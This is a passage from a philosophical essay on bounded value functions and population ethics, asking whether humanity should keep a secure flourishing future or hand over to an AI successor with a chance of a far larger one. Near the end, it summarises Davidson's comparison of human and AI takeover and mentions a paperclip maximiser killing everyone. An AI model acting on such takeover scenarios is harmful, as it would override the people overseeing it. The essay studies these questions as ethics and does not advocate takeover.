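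Distant civilisations could add far more value. Tarsney and Thomas cite estimates that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, and that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part. So if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it is out of our reach. If S fills one galaxy, and one galaxy in every 300 billion has an equally good civilisation of its own, there would be at least ten such civilisations, and p* would fall from 0.50 to 0.08. If every galaxy out of reach were as good as the galaxies in L, p* would be within 1 per cent of its value on the total view.

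Nobody knows whether any such civilisations exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are very likely a vast number of them if the universe is as big as leading cosmological theories imply, while Tarsney and Thomas call the hypothesis entirely speculative.

This uncertainty helps the argument for S, because a person who maximises expected value has to average over the possible backgrounds. Suppose she thinks that B is equally likely to be 0 or 10¹⁵, again with k = S = 1. In the empty universe, S adds 0.5 and L adds 1. In the crowded one, L adds about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ and S adds far less. The crowded universe contributes almost nothing to the comparison, so p* stays at 0.50, even if she is 99 per cent sure that the universe is crowded. Her threshold drops much only when the chance of an empty universe falls to around 1 in 10²⁰. Moderate backgrounds matter a little more, but an even chance of B =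 0 or B = 8 still gives 0.46, compared with 0.10 if she knew that B was 8.

So a view bounded over the whole universe is linear in practice only if its holder is nearly certain that the universe is crowded. Similarly, Tarsney and Thomas say their results apply to gambles only if a large background is certain, and they list uncertainty about the background as a question for future work. The drawback of this reply is that she acts as if humanity were alone while believing that it almost certainly is not.

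### Average and number-dampened views

For views on which x is the number of lives, the background is much larger, because a being with zero welfare adds no good but still counts towards the population. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many of these views behave like additive ones when the background is big enough. An additive view, such as the total view, gives each life a value that does not depend on any other life.

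The proof is easiest to follow for the average view. Suppose n people with an average welfare of q join a background of Z beings whose average is c. The overall average changes by

n(q − c) / (Z + n).

When Z is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the options rank by n(q − c), the total amount by which the new lives exceed c. An additive theory called the critical-level view adds up exactly this quantity.

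The paper's example begins with ten billion people at a welfare of 1, who can either raise their own welfare to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists in the universe, raising everyone to 2 gives the higher average, however many new people they could create. But suppose the universe also contains 10²⁰ animals with an average welfare of zero. Raising the ten billion people to 2 then adds 10¹⁰ to total welfare, while creating a trillion new people adds 1.5 × 10¹². The number of beings is almost the same either way, so creating the new people raises the average about 150 times as much.

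The number-dampened theories of Hurka and Ng, which behave like the average view once f has flattened, also approach a critical-level view. This holds for any concave f with a ceiling. Theories that subtract a penalty for inequality approach prioritarianism, an additive view on which gains to worse-off people count for more.

One theory does not approach any additive view. It ranks people from the worst off upwards and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the person before. With a large background population, adding a single excellent life slightly below the best in existence can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems crazy to them.

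If the average welfare of the background is zero and the lives in S and L are equally good, the average view gives

p* = S(Z + L) / (L(Z + S)),

where S and L are now numbers of lives. This is the threshold that x/(x + k) gives without a background, with Z in place of k. A person who holds the average view therefore has her scale set by the number of beings that have ever lived, and she cannot choose it. To estimate that number, Tarsney and Thomas suppose that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. The next table applies their figures to a utopia of 10¹⁵ lives, with L far larger than any of these backgrounds.

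| Background | Number of beings | p* on the average view |
|---|---|---|
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and brain cells | 10¹³ | 0.99 |
| Past mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a person | 10¹⁶ | 0.09 |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0015 |
| All vertebrates of the last 500 million years | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 in a million |

Whether she should risk a million-year utopia depends on how much a mouse counts. If the background consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If the aliens are better off on average than the inhabitants of L would be, adding L would lower the universe's average and make things worse.

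A large background also makes extinction a much greater loss. Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion people with a welfare of 1 who can protect a future population of 10¹⁷ with a welfare of 2. On the average view with no background, it is worth giving up 2 per cent of everyone's present welfare to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 10²⁰ background lives with a welfare of 0, the same sacrifice is worth making to cut the risk by one in a billion. With a large background, the average view therefore gives a strong reason to protect S from disaster, but an even stronger reason to risk S for a chance of L.

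### Calibrating with the happy professor

Spears and Stefánsson (2024) argue in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* that variable-value theories must be close to the total view even if no aliens or animals exist. As in their earlier paper, they start from the judgement that adding a happy professor would not make history worse, but here they test theories that have a ceiling.

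One theory is of Ng's type, with results that correspond to f(N) = 1 − e^(−N/α), so α is the population scale at which additional people start to add less value. The other is the rank-discounted theory that leads to the Snobbish Conclusion. It gives the person at rank r, counting from the worst off, a weight of β^r, and it is close to the total view when β is close to 1.

The calculation assumes that 120 billion people have lived so far, and that the future population is vast and on average much better off than the professor. For her existence to count as an improvement even though she lowers the average, f must still rise steeply when N is already enormous. This requires α to be at least 2.35 trillion lives and β to be at least 0.999999999999777.

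Spears and Stefánsson measure how far these theories are from the total view by comparing ten billion excellent lives with a larger population whose lives are 1 per cent as good. On the total view, the larger population is better once it exceeds 1 trillion people. The threshold is 1.30 trillion on the first theory and 1.13 trillion on the second, so anyone who rejects the total view because of such trades gains very little by switching to either theory.

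The consequences for L are more severe, because the minimum α grows in proportion to the population that the test assumes. Spears and Stefánsson's argument needs only the judgement that adding the professor would not be bad if the future were very large and very good, whether or not it will be. Suppose someone judges this about a history that contains L, whose inhabitants are three times as well off as the professor. Her α must then be at least 1.3 times the population of L. If S has one 20-billionth of L's population and its inhabitants are as well off as L's, p* is at most about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹¹ on the total view.

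A person can avoid the calibration result by capping how much any one life can contribute, however good it is. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge this option but point out that enormous gains to people who are already well off would then add no moral value. Someone who applies v to total welfare doesn't need the cap, since any good life raises the total whatever k is. The calibration result therefore counts against applying diminishing value to the number of lives, but not against v(x) when x is total welfare.

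### When a change is small enough to be linear

Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on the fact that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, but how short depends on the curve. The slope of x/(x + k) is k/(x + k)², which halves each time x + k grows by about 41 per cent, so when x is already large, only a huge addition changes the slope noticeably. The slope of 1 − e^(−x/k) halves with every additional 0.69k, whatever the starting value of x.

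As the comparison of value with risk attitude showed, background good shrinks every difference in value on the exponential curve by the same factor. That factor, e^(−B/k), cancels out of the threshold and leaves

p* = (1 − e^(−S/k)) / (1 − e^(−L/k)).

With k = S this is 0.63, whether B is zero or 10¹⁵. A change is small on this curve only if it is small compared with k, and neither S nor L is. So a bounded view of the whole universe does not always become linear when the universe is big. It becomes linear if k is much larger than L, or if the curve keeps straightening as x grows, as x/(x + k) does.

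A defender of S can therefore stay cautious by choosing the exponential and setting k at a human scale. However, she set k by asking how much would be nearly enough for humanity. If v measures the goodness of the whole universe, k should be how much would be nearly enough for the universe, and it would be a strange coincidence if that matched the size of a good society around one star.

The exponential also makes everything people do nearly worthless if the universe already contains a great deal of value. With B at 10¹⁵ times k, the total falls short of the ceiling by a fraction with more than 400 trillion zeros after the decimal point, and neither S nor L could add more than that. S and L can still be compared, but anything of value outside v would outweigh the difference between them. For example, if keeping a trivial promise had any fixed value of its own, it would be right to keep it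 even if that caused human extinction.

The strangest results come from adding up many choices. Suppose a thousand civilisations, too far apart ever to meet, each choose between S and an independent 60 per cent chance of L. With k = S, the exponential gives S 63 per cent of the maximum value, so each should refuse the gamble. If they all refuse, the universe contains a thousand times S. If they all accept, about 600 succeed, and the universe almost certainly contains more than 10 trillion times S. If the exponential is applied to the whole universe, it is still better for all of them to refuse, but only because of a 1 in 10³⁹⁸ chance that every gamble fails. If x/(x + k) is applied to the whole universe instead, they should all accept.

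### Valuing only the difference humanity makes

Many people would rather leave the rest of the universe out of the calculation. On a difference-making view, v applies only to what humanity's choice adds, so B drops out and p* is again v(S)/v(L) for any bounded curve. A cautious person can then keep a low k regardless of how many aliens there are.

This is a familiar way to think about doing good. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) note in *On the desire to make a difference* that Peter Singer and one of their co-authors have described their aims this way. It seems harmless because people can control only the difference they make, and the option that adds the most good usually also leaves the most good in the world.

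Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a big difference can conflict with benevolence, which they take to be a desire for the world to be better. In their example, Jon hears that a landslide has trapped people in a nearby town. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, his help will save two people and one will die. Someone who wants above all to make a big difference should hope that the disaster is severe, but a benevolent person would not hope for that.

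Jon cannot choose how bad the landslide is, so his odd preference does no harm. But a person who applies a concave function to the difference she makes may violate stochastic dominance, which *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes as formalising the idea that one ought to prefer a chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance.

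Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain aliens who have already spread through it and whose lives amount to 10 units of good. A human society that stays at home will produce 4 units in either case. An AI successor would produce 15 units if the rest of the universe were empty, but aliens would destroy it. The table shows the total good in the universe.

| | Empty universe | Universe with aliens |
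|---|---|---|
| Keep the human society | 4 | 14 |
| Hand over to the successor | 15 | 10 |

Keeping the human society gives the universe an even chance of containing 4 or 14 units of value, while the handover gives it an even chance of 10 or 15. The handover stochastically dominates, because 10 is more than 4 and 15 is more than 14. Anyone who wants the universe to contain more good should choose it, however cautious she is. But the difference humanity makes is 4 units for certain if it keeps its society, and an even chance of 15 or nothing if it hands over. If a difference of x units is valued at x/(x + k), with k = 4, keeping the human society has an expected value of 0.50 and the handover 0.39, so keeping it is better on a difference-making view.

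Defenders of difference-making views can reply that if there are aliens, the human society really is better, because a handover would lose 4 units. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, points out that the standard version of such a view never favours an option that is worse in every possible state of the world, and that someone who cares about the difference she makes may see no need for more. This reply carries some weight for a person deciding about her own projects, but it is less convincing for a choice about the future of civilisation, where the only reason to prefer S was supposed to be that it leads to a better outcome.

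*Exceeding Expectations* argues that, under plausible conditions, respecting stochastic dominance supports most of expected value's ordinary recommendations while allowing people to decline tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. So a person could reject difference-making views to respect stochastic dominance and still refuse to risk a flourishing galaxy on a 1 in 20 billion chance of L.

Another problem arises when many people hold the same view. People who are each cautious about their own difference can together bring about something worse, which Greaves and colleagues call collective defeat. For example, if each of the thousand civilisations applies the exponential to its own difference, each refuses a 60 per cent chance of L, and the universe ends up with a tiny fraction of the good it would almost certainly have had if they had all accepted.

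### Making a difference compared with what

A difference-making view also needs a baseline, usually what would happen if one did nothing. St Jules objects that nothing in the consequences themselves makes doing nothing special. If the baseline is instead someone's current plan, every change of plan brings new risks that count for more than its benefits, so she will tend to stick with that plan.

For AI, the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose k = S and a handover has a 40 per cent chance of success. Measured against extinction, S scores 0.5 and the handover 0.4, so people should keep S. But AI companies might carry out the handover unless somebody stops them, so the handover may be the more natural baseline. Stopping it then has a 60 per cent chance of adding S and a 40 per cent chance of losing nearly all of L. If the curve for losses mirrors the curve for gains, stopping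 it scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so people should let it go ahead. A handover therefore needs at least a 50 per cent chance of success if the baseline is extinction, but only a one-in-three chance if the baseline is a handover that is already coming.

St Jules proposes several repairs, including one that restores stochastic dominance. It compares the worst outcome of an option with the worst outcome of the baseline, and the best with the best, instead of comparing the two in each state of the world. In the example with the aliens, doing nothing leaves 0 or 10 units and the handover leaves 10 or 15, so the handover counts as adding 10 or 5 units and ranks above the human society. The repair works because it counts the aliens' 10 units, so it gives up the feature that made difference-making views attractive. St Jules notes that one could leave out unaffected beings before matching the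 outcomes, but then the violations of dominance return.

### Whether distant lives should affect the choice

Many people will still feel that the good in another galaxy cannot be relevant to whether humans should hand over the Earth. Suppose that k = S = 1 and the universe is known to be otherwise empty. A person who applies x/(x + k) to everything should then refuse a handover with a 40 per cent chance of success. If astronomers discovered ten flourishing galaxies, she should accept one with a 10 per cent chance, even though S, L and the danger had not changed. Hudson raised the same kind of objection to the average view, using the examples of a hermit and the ancient Egyptians.

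*ex post average utilitarianism can be worse for all affected* (2023) suggests a reply for defenders of the average view. They can say that how well the Egyptians lived is morally relevant, so a theory isn't flawed for taking it into account. A defender of a bounded v can answer in the same way. If good adds less when there is more of it, then how much there is must matter, wherever it is. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to use v to protect S, because it concedes that B counts in full.

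If distant populations count, other agents can also influence people by adding to those populations. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way holds the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy holds the total view. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with almost no welfare and send proof that they had done so. The background population would then be so large that people in the Milky Way would start to act as if they held the total view too. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a weighty objection, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

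One could instead apply v only to the part of the universe that a choice can affect, which excludes the Egyptians and the remotest galaxies. Nick Bostrom has discussed this as a "causal domain restriction". Tarsney and Thomas object that it abandons the idea that people should make the world as a whole better, since an act could improve the future while making the total history worse. They also object that it leaves a large background population in place, because most choices hardly affect the number of wild animals at each level of welfare over the next century, and these animals will include at least 10¹² mammals.

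The third objection is that people who live at different times will work against each other even if they agree about everything. In the paper's example, two people both rank outcomes by the average welfare of lives in their own future. The first can create either a person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead when the second chooses, or a person with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive. The second then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, the second will create the one at 6, and the first's average will be 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will create the three at 5 to dilute the unhappy life's effect on the average, and the first's average will be 3.5. The first therefore creates the unhappy life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which the first would have scored at 3.75.

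A bounded v has the same problem if it is applied only to the future. Suppose a society begins S, applies x/(x + k) to its future with k = S/4, and will have one chance to gamble, halfway through. At the start, the first half of S counts as good that the society can't lose by gambling, so it plans to gamble if the chance of winning is above 40 per cent. At the halfway point, the first half is in the past and only the second half counts, with a value of 0.67, so the society will refuse to gamble if the chance is below 67 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, it will plan to gamble and then change its mind, although it has learned nothing new.

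## Adding futures that are worse than extinction

The calculations so far have mostly treated extinction, with a value of 0, as the worst result of a handover. Suppose instead that a handover leads to L with probability p and otherwise to D. It is exactly as good as a secure S when p × v(L) + (1 − p) × v(D) = v(S), so the break-even probability is

p* = [v(S) − v(D)] / [v(L) − v(D)].

If v(D) is 0, this is the earlier formula. The table uses v(S) = 0.8 and v(L) = 1.

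| v(D) | p* | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 in 5 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 |
| −10 | 0.98 | 1 in 55 |
| −10,000 | 0.99998 | 1 in 50,000 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the last value to illustrate the worst feasible future on a view that limits how much good can count but not how much bad can.

Many failures would end in extinction or an empty universe, not in D. If a share q of failures leads to D and the rest to extinction, q × v(D) replaces v(D) in the formula. If v(D) is −10,000 and only one failure in a thousand leads to D, p* is still 0.98.

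The possibility of D also makes the total view more cautious. Let S be one flourishing galaxy, L 20 billion of them, and D 20 billion galaxies that are as bad as L's are good. If every failure led to D, p* on the total view would rise from 1 in 20 billion to one half. If one failure in a thousand led to D, p* would be about 1 in 1,000. So someone who thinks some failures would be about as bad as L is good can reject gambles with a small chance of L without believing that value has a ceiling.

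### A ceiling on good without a floor on bad

Someone who already has S can gain at most 0.2 from L, because v has a ceiling of 1. How much she can lose depends on how v values futures that contain more bad than good. The formula x/(x + k) doesn't work for these futures, because it falls towards minus infinity as x approaches −k and becomes positive below −k, which makes no sense. She needs another curve for them, such as the mirror image of the curve for good futures, which has a floor at −1, or the straight line x/k, which has no floor.

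Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful floor implausible, because it seems one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it much bigger or its suffering worse. Beard and Kaczmarek report in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Derek Parfit similarly thought the badness of adding a person with a life of unbearable suffering should never diminish.

With the straight line, even a tiny chance of D can be enough reason to refuse L. If k is a quarter of S and D is 20 billion galaxies of suffering, v(D) is −80 billion, so a person with this view should refuse L if the chance of D is more than 1 in 400 billion.

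The function 1 − e^(−x/k) is more extreme, because its value falls faster and faster as x becomes more negative. It is about −22,000 at x = −10k and about −485 million at x = −20k, so this doubling of the suffering makes the future about 22,000 times worse. If v(S) is 0.8, a future needs only about six times as much bad as S has good to reach −22,000. Anyone who adopts this function because distant civilisations do not change how it ranks options also has to accept how it treats D, and a large, happy background does not make that treatment less extreme.

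### Adding goods and bads separately or jointly

Most futures would contain both goods and bads, so the order of the calculation matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. Separate aggregation applies v to the total goods, g, and the total bads, b, and then adds the results, giving v(g) + v(−b). Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods before applying v, giving v(g − b).

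They compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose k is 1 and the curve for bads mirrors the curve for goods. With separate aggregation, the first future has a value of 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so the second is better. With joint aggregation, the first has a value of v(9) = 0.90 and the second still 0.83, so the first is better. The rankings differ because v is close to its ceiling. If k were 100, v would be nearly linear over these amounts and the first future would be better under both methods.

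Separate aggregation matters a great deal for L. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars of the affectable universe, where one part in 10²² is bad instead of good. They liken this to today's world spending a tiny fraction of a cent on bad things. But the bad part is still a whole star system of suffering. If S is a common-sense utopia around one star, with a value of 0.8, the suffering has a value of −0.8 on the mirror-image curve. The goods have a value of almost 1, so the whole civilisation is worth about 0.2.

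A person who holds this view should therefore keep S even if the handover were certain to produce this civilisation. L would be better than an S without suffering only if the total suffering across all its stars were less than a sixteenth of the amount of good in S. If bads count linearly, the same civilisation has a value of −3, so it would be better for humanity to die out than to become it. This caution is not specific to AI, since a human civilisation of that size would have to meet the same standard.

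Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this kind of result with a population that grows by adding exact copies of itself. If each copy contains k units of good and a thousandth as much bad, and bads count linearly, one copy has a value of 0.499. The total rises to 0.94 with 31 copies, returns to 0 with 999 and falls to −9 with 10,000, although the last copy is no worse than the first. They call this Another Absurd Conclusion.

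Parfit's own Absurd Conclusion concerned views that set a ceiling on the value of good lives in each period of history. He imagined an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On these views, if everyone lived in the same century, the ceiling would limit the value of the good lives and the outcome would be very bad. If the same lives were spread over ten billion centuries, the outcome would be very good. Parfit rejected the ceiling, and he later held that the value of lives worth living never diminishes and has no upper limit. Anyone who defends S with a ceiling on good and no floor on bad has to explain why he was wrong to reject the ceiling.

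Joint aggregation avoids the problem with copies, because a population with a thousand times as much good as bad stays good at any size. But it has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If N units of good exactly offset one unit of bad, a future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises the value to 0.8. It seems wrong that such a small change could take such a mixed future from as good as extinction to nearly ideal.

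Scale-tipping also weakens the case for S, because it makes it much easier for a successor civilisation to succeed. Suppose that S is a flourishing galaxy with no suffering, and that AI systems would fill 12 billion galaxies with good lives and 8 billion with equally intense suffering. The surplus of 4 billion galaxies gives this future almost the maximum possible value, so joint aggregation ranks it above S. Few people who want to protect a modest human future would call that a successful handover.

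### What goes wrong with a floor

A floor stops D from dominating every decision, but it also gives further suffering little weight once there is already a lot of it. Suppose the world contains 99k units of bad and no good, so the mirror-image curve gives it a value of −0.99. No amount of further suffering can lower this by more than 0.01. On separate aggregation, it would then be right to add any amount of torture in exchange for about k/100 units of good. On joint aggregation, it would be right to accept a 50/50 gamble between offsetting all the existing suffering and multiplying it by any number.

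The same thing happens in a choice between two handovers. Suppose the first has a 90 per cent chance of L and otherwise leads to a D with 99k units of bad. The second has a 90.05 per cent chance of L, but its D would be a billion times larger. A person with this floor should prefer the second.

William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) calls this the cheap suffering problem. The theory it proposes is bounded, and an experience adds less value when there are already many others like it. MacAskill argues that any view with a floor has the problem if it also maximises expected value. In his example, someone thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. She can do nothing, or she can act, which adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. On such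 a view, she should act.

But MacAskill also shows that if value has a ceiling but no floor, a billion galaxies of suffering for certain would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a vanishingly small chance of some vast number of lives just short of worth living. He concludes that one has to accept this kind of fanaticism, accept that additional suffering eventually matters very little, or stop maximising expected value. He considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory.

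One compromise is to set the floor extremely low, so that additional suffering counts for little only in worlds far worse than any we are likely to face. But in the choice between S and L, a very low floor has much the same effect as having no floor. If the floor is at −10,000 and D is close to it, p* is still 0.99998.

### When the view prefers extinction to S

A very negative D also threatens the human future. Suppose S has a chance s of turning into D, and otherwise lasts. Its expected value is (1 − s) × 0.8 + s × v(D), which falls to zero when

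s = 0.8 / (0.8 − v(D)).

If v(D) is −1, S is better than extinction unless its chance of becoming D is above 44 per cent. If v(D) is −10, the limit is 7 per cent, and if it is −10,000, the limit is 1 in 12,500. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a human future has a lower chance than that of becoming D. The argument meant to justify keeping S rather than gambling would then imply that we should end humanity, as Pettigrew's argument did for a donor with a moderate aversion to risk.

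Moorhouse and MacAskill note that views without a floor may favour extinction in this way, though perhaps not if aliens are likely to settle our part of the universe after us and are more likely than us to have a terrible future. That exception doesn't support S as good in itself, since it relies only on humanity being less likely than the aliens to have a terrible future.

The view may even favour the handover. Suppose v(D) is −10,000 and the probability of ending in D is 1 in 10,000 higher for a human future than for a handover. The extra risk lowers the expected value of the human future by 1 unit, which is more than S is worth. The handover would then be better even if it could never produce L, as long as its other failures were no worse than extinction.

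A less extreme v(D) leaves more room for the argument for S. MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, suffering should count roughly 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. (How to weigh views with a floor against views without one is a separate problem.) If D is as large as L and counts 10 times as much, v(D) is −10. A handover with a 93 per cent chance of L, a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of D then has an expected value of 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73. Without the chance of D, it would be well worth taking.

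Whether S is better than the handover now depends on its chance of becoming D. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, S has an expected value of 0.79, and people should keep it. If the chance is 2 per cent, the same as for the handover, the value falls to 0.58 and they should accept the handover. The two options are equal when the chance is about 0.65 per cent, a third of the handover's. So the argument holds if a human future is much less likely than a handover to end in D, and if that risk is also low enough for S to be better than extinction.

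### Whether a human future is safer

Human history gives reason to worry that people could create futures worse than extinction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which David Althaus posted in February 2026, identifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including the Second World War and those of Stalin's and Mao's regimes. Fanaticism here means moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus adds that sadists enjoy inflicting suffering and that fanatics may think it good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a group that could include most people. Future technology would let them inflict suffering on a far larger scale.

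A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post on fanaticism contrasted fanatics with pure conquerors, who have no motive to make anyone suffer forever. An AI with strange goals may be like a conqueror in this way. For example, a paperclip maximiser would kill everyone, but it would gain nothing from keeping them in pain.

People can also cause immense suffering without wanting to. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, perhaps enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A society that treats digital minds as property, as people treat software today, could repeat this with many more victims.

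Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that evolution often rewarded cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. The people most likely to seize power are likely to be unusually callous, and may be vengeful or sadistic. He expects AI systems capable of a takeover to be better than humans at avoiding disastrous mistakes involving threats, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

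There are also several reasons to think an AI takeover could be worse than a human one. Davidson grants that we know much less about what future AIs will value than about what people value, so the range of possible outcomes is wider. If an AI seized power, its training would also have failed in at least one important way. Developers may increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Human rulers often behave badly because it helps them keep power, and they would have less reason to do so once their position was secure. In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier had reached the opposite view.

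Davidson compares two kinds of takeover, and S is neither. S has ended war and lets people live as they like, so by definition it has kept fanatics and dictators out of power for now. The question is how long it can keep them out.

The small size of S could also limit how bad its future gets. If k is a quarter of S and harm counts in proportion to its amount, a solar system as full of suffering as S is of happiness has a value of −4. If that were the worst that could happen to a human society, S would be better than extinction as long as the chance of that outcome was below 1 in 6. The same suffering around all 10²² stars would have a value of −4 × 10²². But a human regime cruel enough to create D would have no reason to respect the size limit. The limit therefore protects people only if such a regime could not remove it, which is not the case in a society that only chooses to stay small.

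## Answering the charge that bounded value is too timid

A person who thinks value has a ceiling will sometimes turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny risk. That looks timid, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every alternative has serious problems too. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

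The same deals can start from S. The table uses the value function x/(x + k) with k = S = 1.

| Deal | Good on offer | Chance of getting it | Expected value, x/(x + k) | Expected value, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.908 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 998 ÷ 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.9960 | 997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.9959 | 9,960 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 4.5 × 10⁹'⁹⁹⁵ |

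The person with the bounded function takes three deals and refuses the fourth. At 1,000 units she is within 0.1 per cent of the maximum value, so even an infinite payoff would not make up for another 0.1 per cent cut in her chances. Someone with a linear function accepts every deal, and after 10,000 of them has about a 0.005 per cent chance of getting anything.

### Why every theory has this problem

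Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, for any cut in probability, however slight, there is a payoff beyond which no increase can make up for the cut. They call a theory reckless if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff would make a gamble at that probability better than the sure good.

If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight cut in its probability. Starting from a sure good, one can therefore make cut after cut, each of them an improvement, until the probability is as small as one likes. The cuts can't stall just above some probability, such as one half, because once the probability is close enough to one half, a single slight cut takes it below. If betterness is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the final gamble, a tiny chance of a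 huge payoff, is better than the sure good, which makes the theory reckless.

The only other option is to give up transitivity. Someone could say that each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before, but that the last is worse than the first. She would then pay to swap the last ticket for the first, and the devil could start again and charge her for every round. Beckstead and Thomas do not examine this option in depth, but they think it is reasonable to find it more attractive after seeing the problems with the others.

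Someone who maximises expected value is timid exactly when they put a ceiling on value, and reckless otherwise. The square root and the logarithm have no ceiling, so they are reckless even though they are concave.

### What timidity costs

Refusing the fourth deal may seem reasonable because the person already has a very good chance of a very good future, so Beckstead and Thomas also give a case in which the payoff is unlikely from the start. A raffle has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in a hundred and 999 lives the other time. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99 times in a hundred and none the other time. Each change looks like an improvement, but together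 they reduce the chance of saving anyone from 10 to 9.9 per cent, and a timid theory may imply that no number of lives can justify that reduction.

How soon a person with a bounded view rejects one of the changes depends on k. Suppose they value saving x lives at x/(x + k). If k is 10¹⁵ lives, the size of a common-sense utopia that lasts a million years, and little else of value exists, they accept 29 changes and reject the thirtieth. That change would save 10³³ lives instead of 10³² in 99 cases out of 100, and 970 instead of 971 in the other. It is hard to believe that one life in the unlikely case matters more than a likely tenfold gain.

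Bounded views also favour some long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the historians of a utopia are almost sure that its past was as good as its present, but cannot rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible history. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the past contained 1,000k of good, and that otherwise it contained almost none. The utopians can choose either to add k/100 of good only if the past was good, or to add k/10,000 only if it was not. With x/(x + k), the smaller and far less likely benefit has about ten times the expected value, because extra good adds much less value when the past already contains a lot. For the same reason, the small chance of an empty universe largely determined the choice between S and L.

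### A gamble that is better for everyone

Another objection is that a bounded v can favour an option that gives every person a worse prospect. Suppose ten people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or a gamble in which all ten get 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The gamble gives each person 1.2 units on average. But with v(x) = x/(x + k) and k = 10, the certain total of 10 has a value of 0.5, while the gamble has an expected value of 0.6 × 20/30 = 0.4.

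Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. Kosonen (2022) proves in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare and maximises the expectation of a utility function with both a ceiling and a floor must sometimes violate it.

A defender of v might reply that people should be cautious about their own welfare too. In a group of ten, though, each person would have to be very cautious to agree with the group's choice. If she valued her own welfare by the group's curve, x/(x + 10), she would still prefer the gamble, by 0.100 to 0.091. She would need a k below 4 to reject it.

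Even then, conflicts arise elsewhere. Suppose Carol values her own welfare at x/(x + 1), which makes her refuse the gamble in the first example. She can now have 1 unit for certain, or 5 units if a coin lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. The second option is better for her, with an expected value of 0.58 against 0.50. Nine other people, whom her choice does not affect, will each have 10 units if the same coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. When v is applied to total welfare with k = 10, the certain option has the higher expected value, 0.496 against 0.476. Carol would gain when the total was already high and lose when it was low, so her gain would add less value than her loss would remove.

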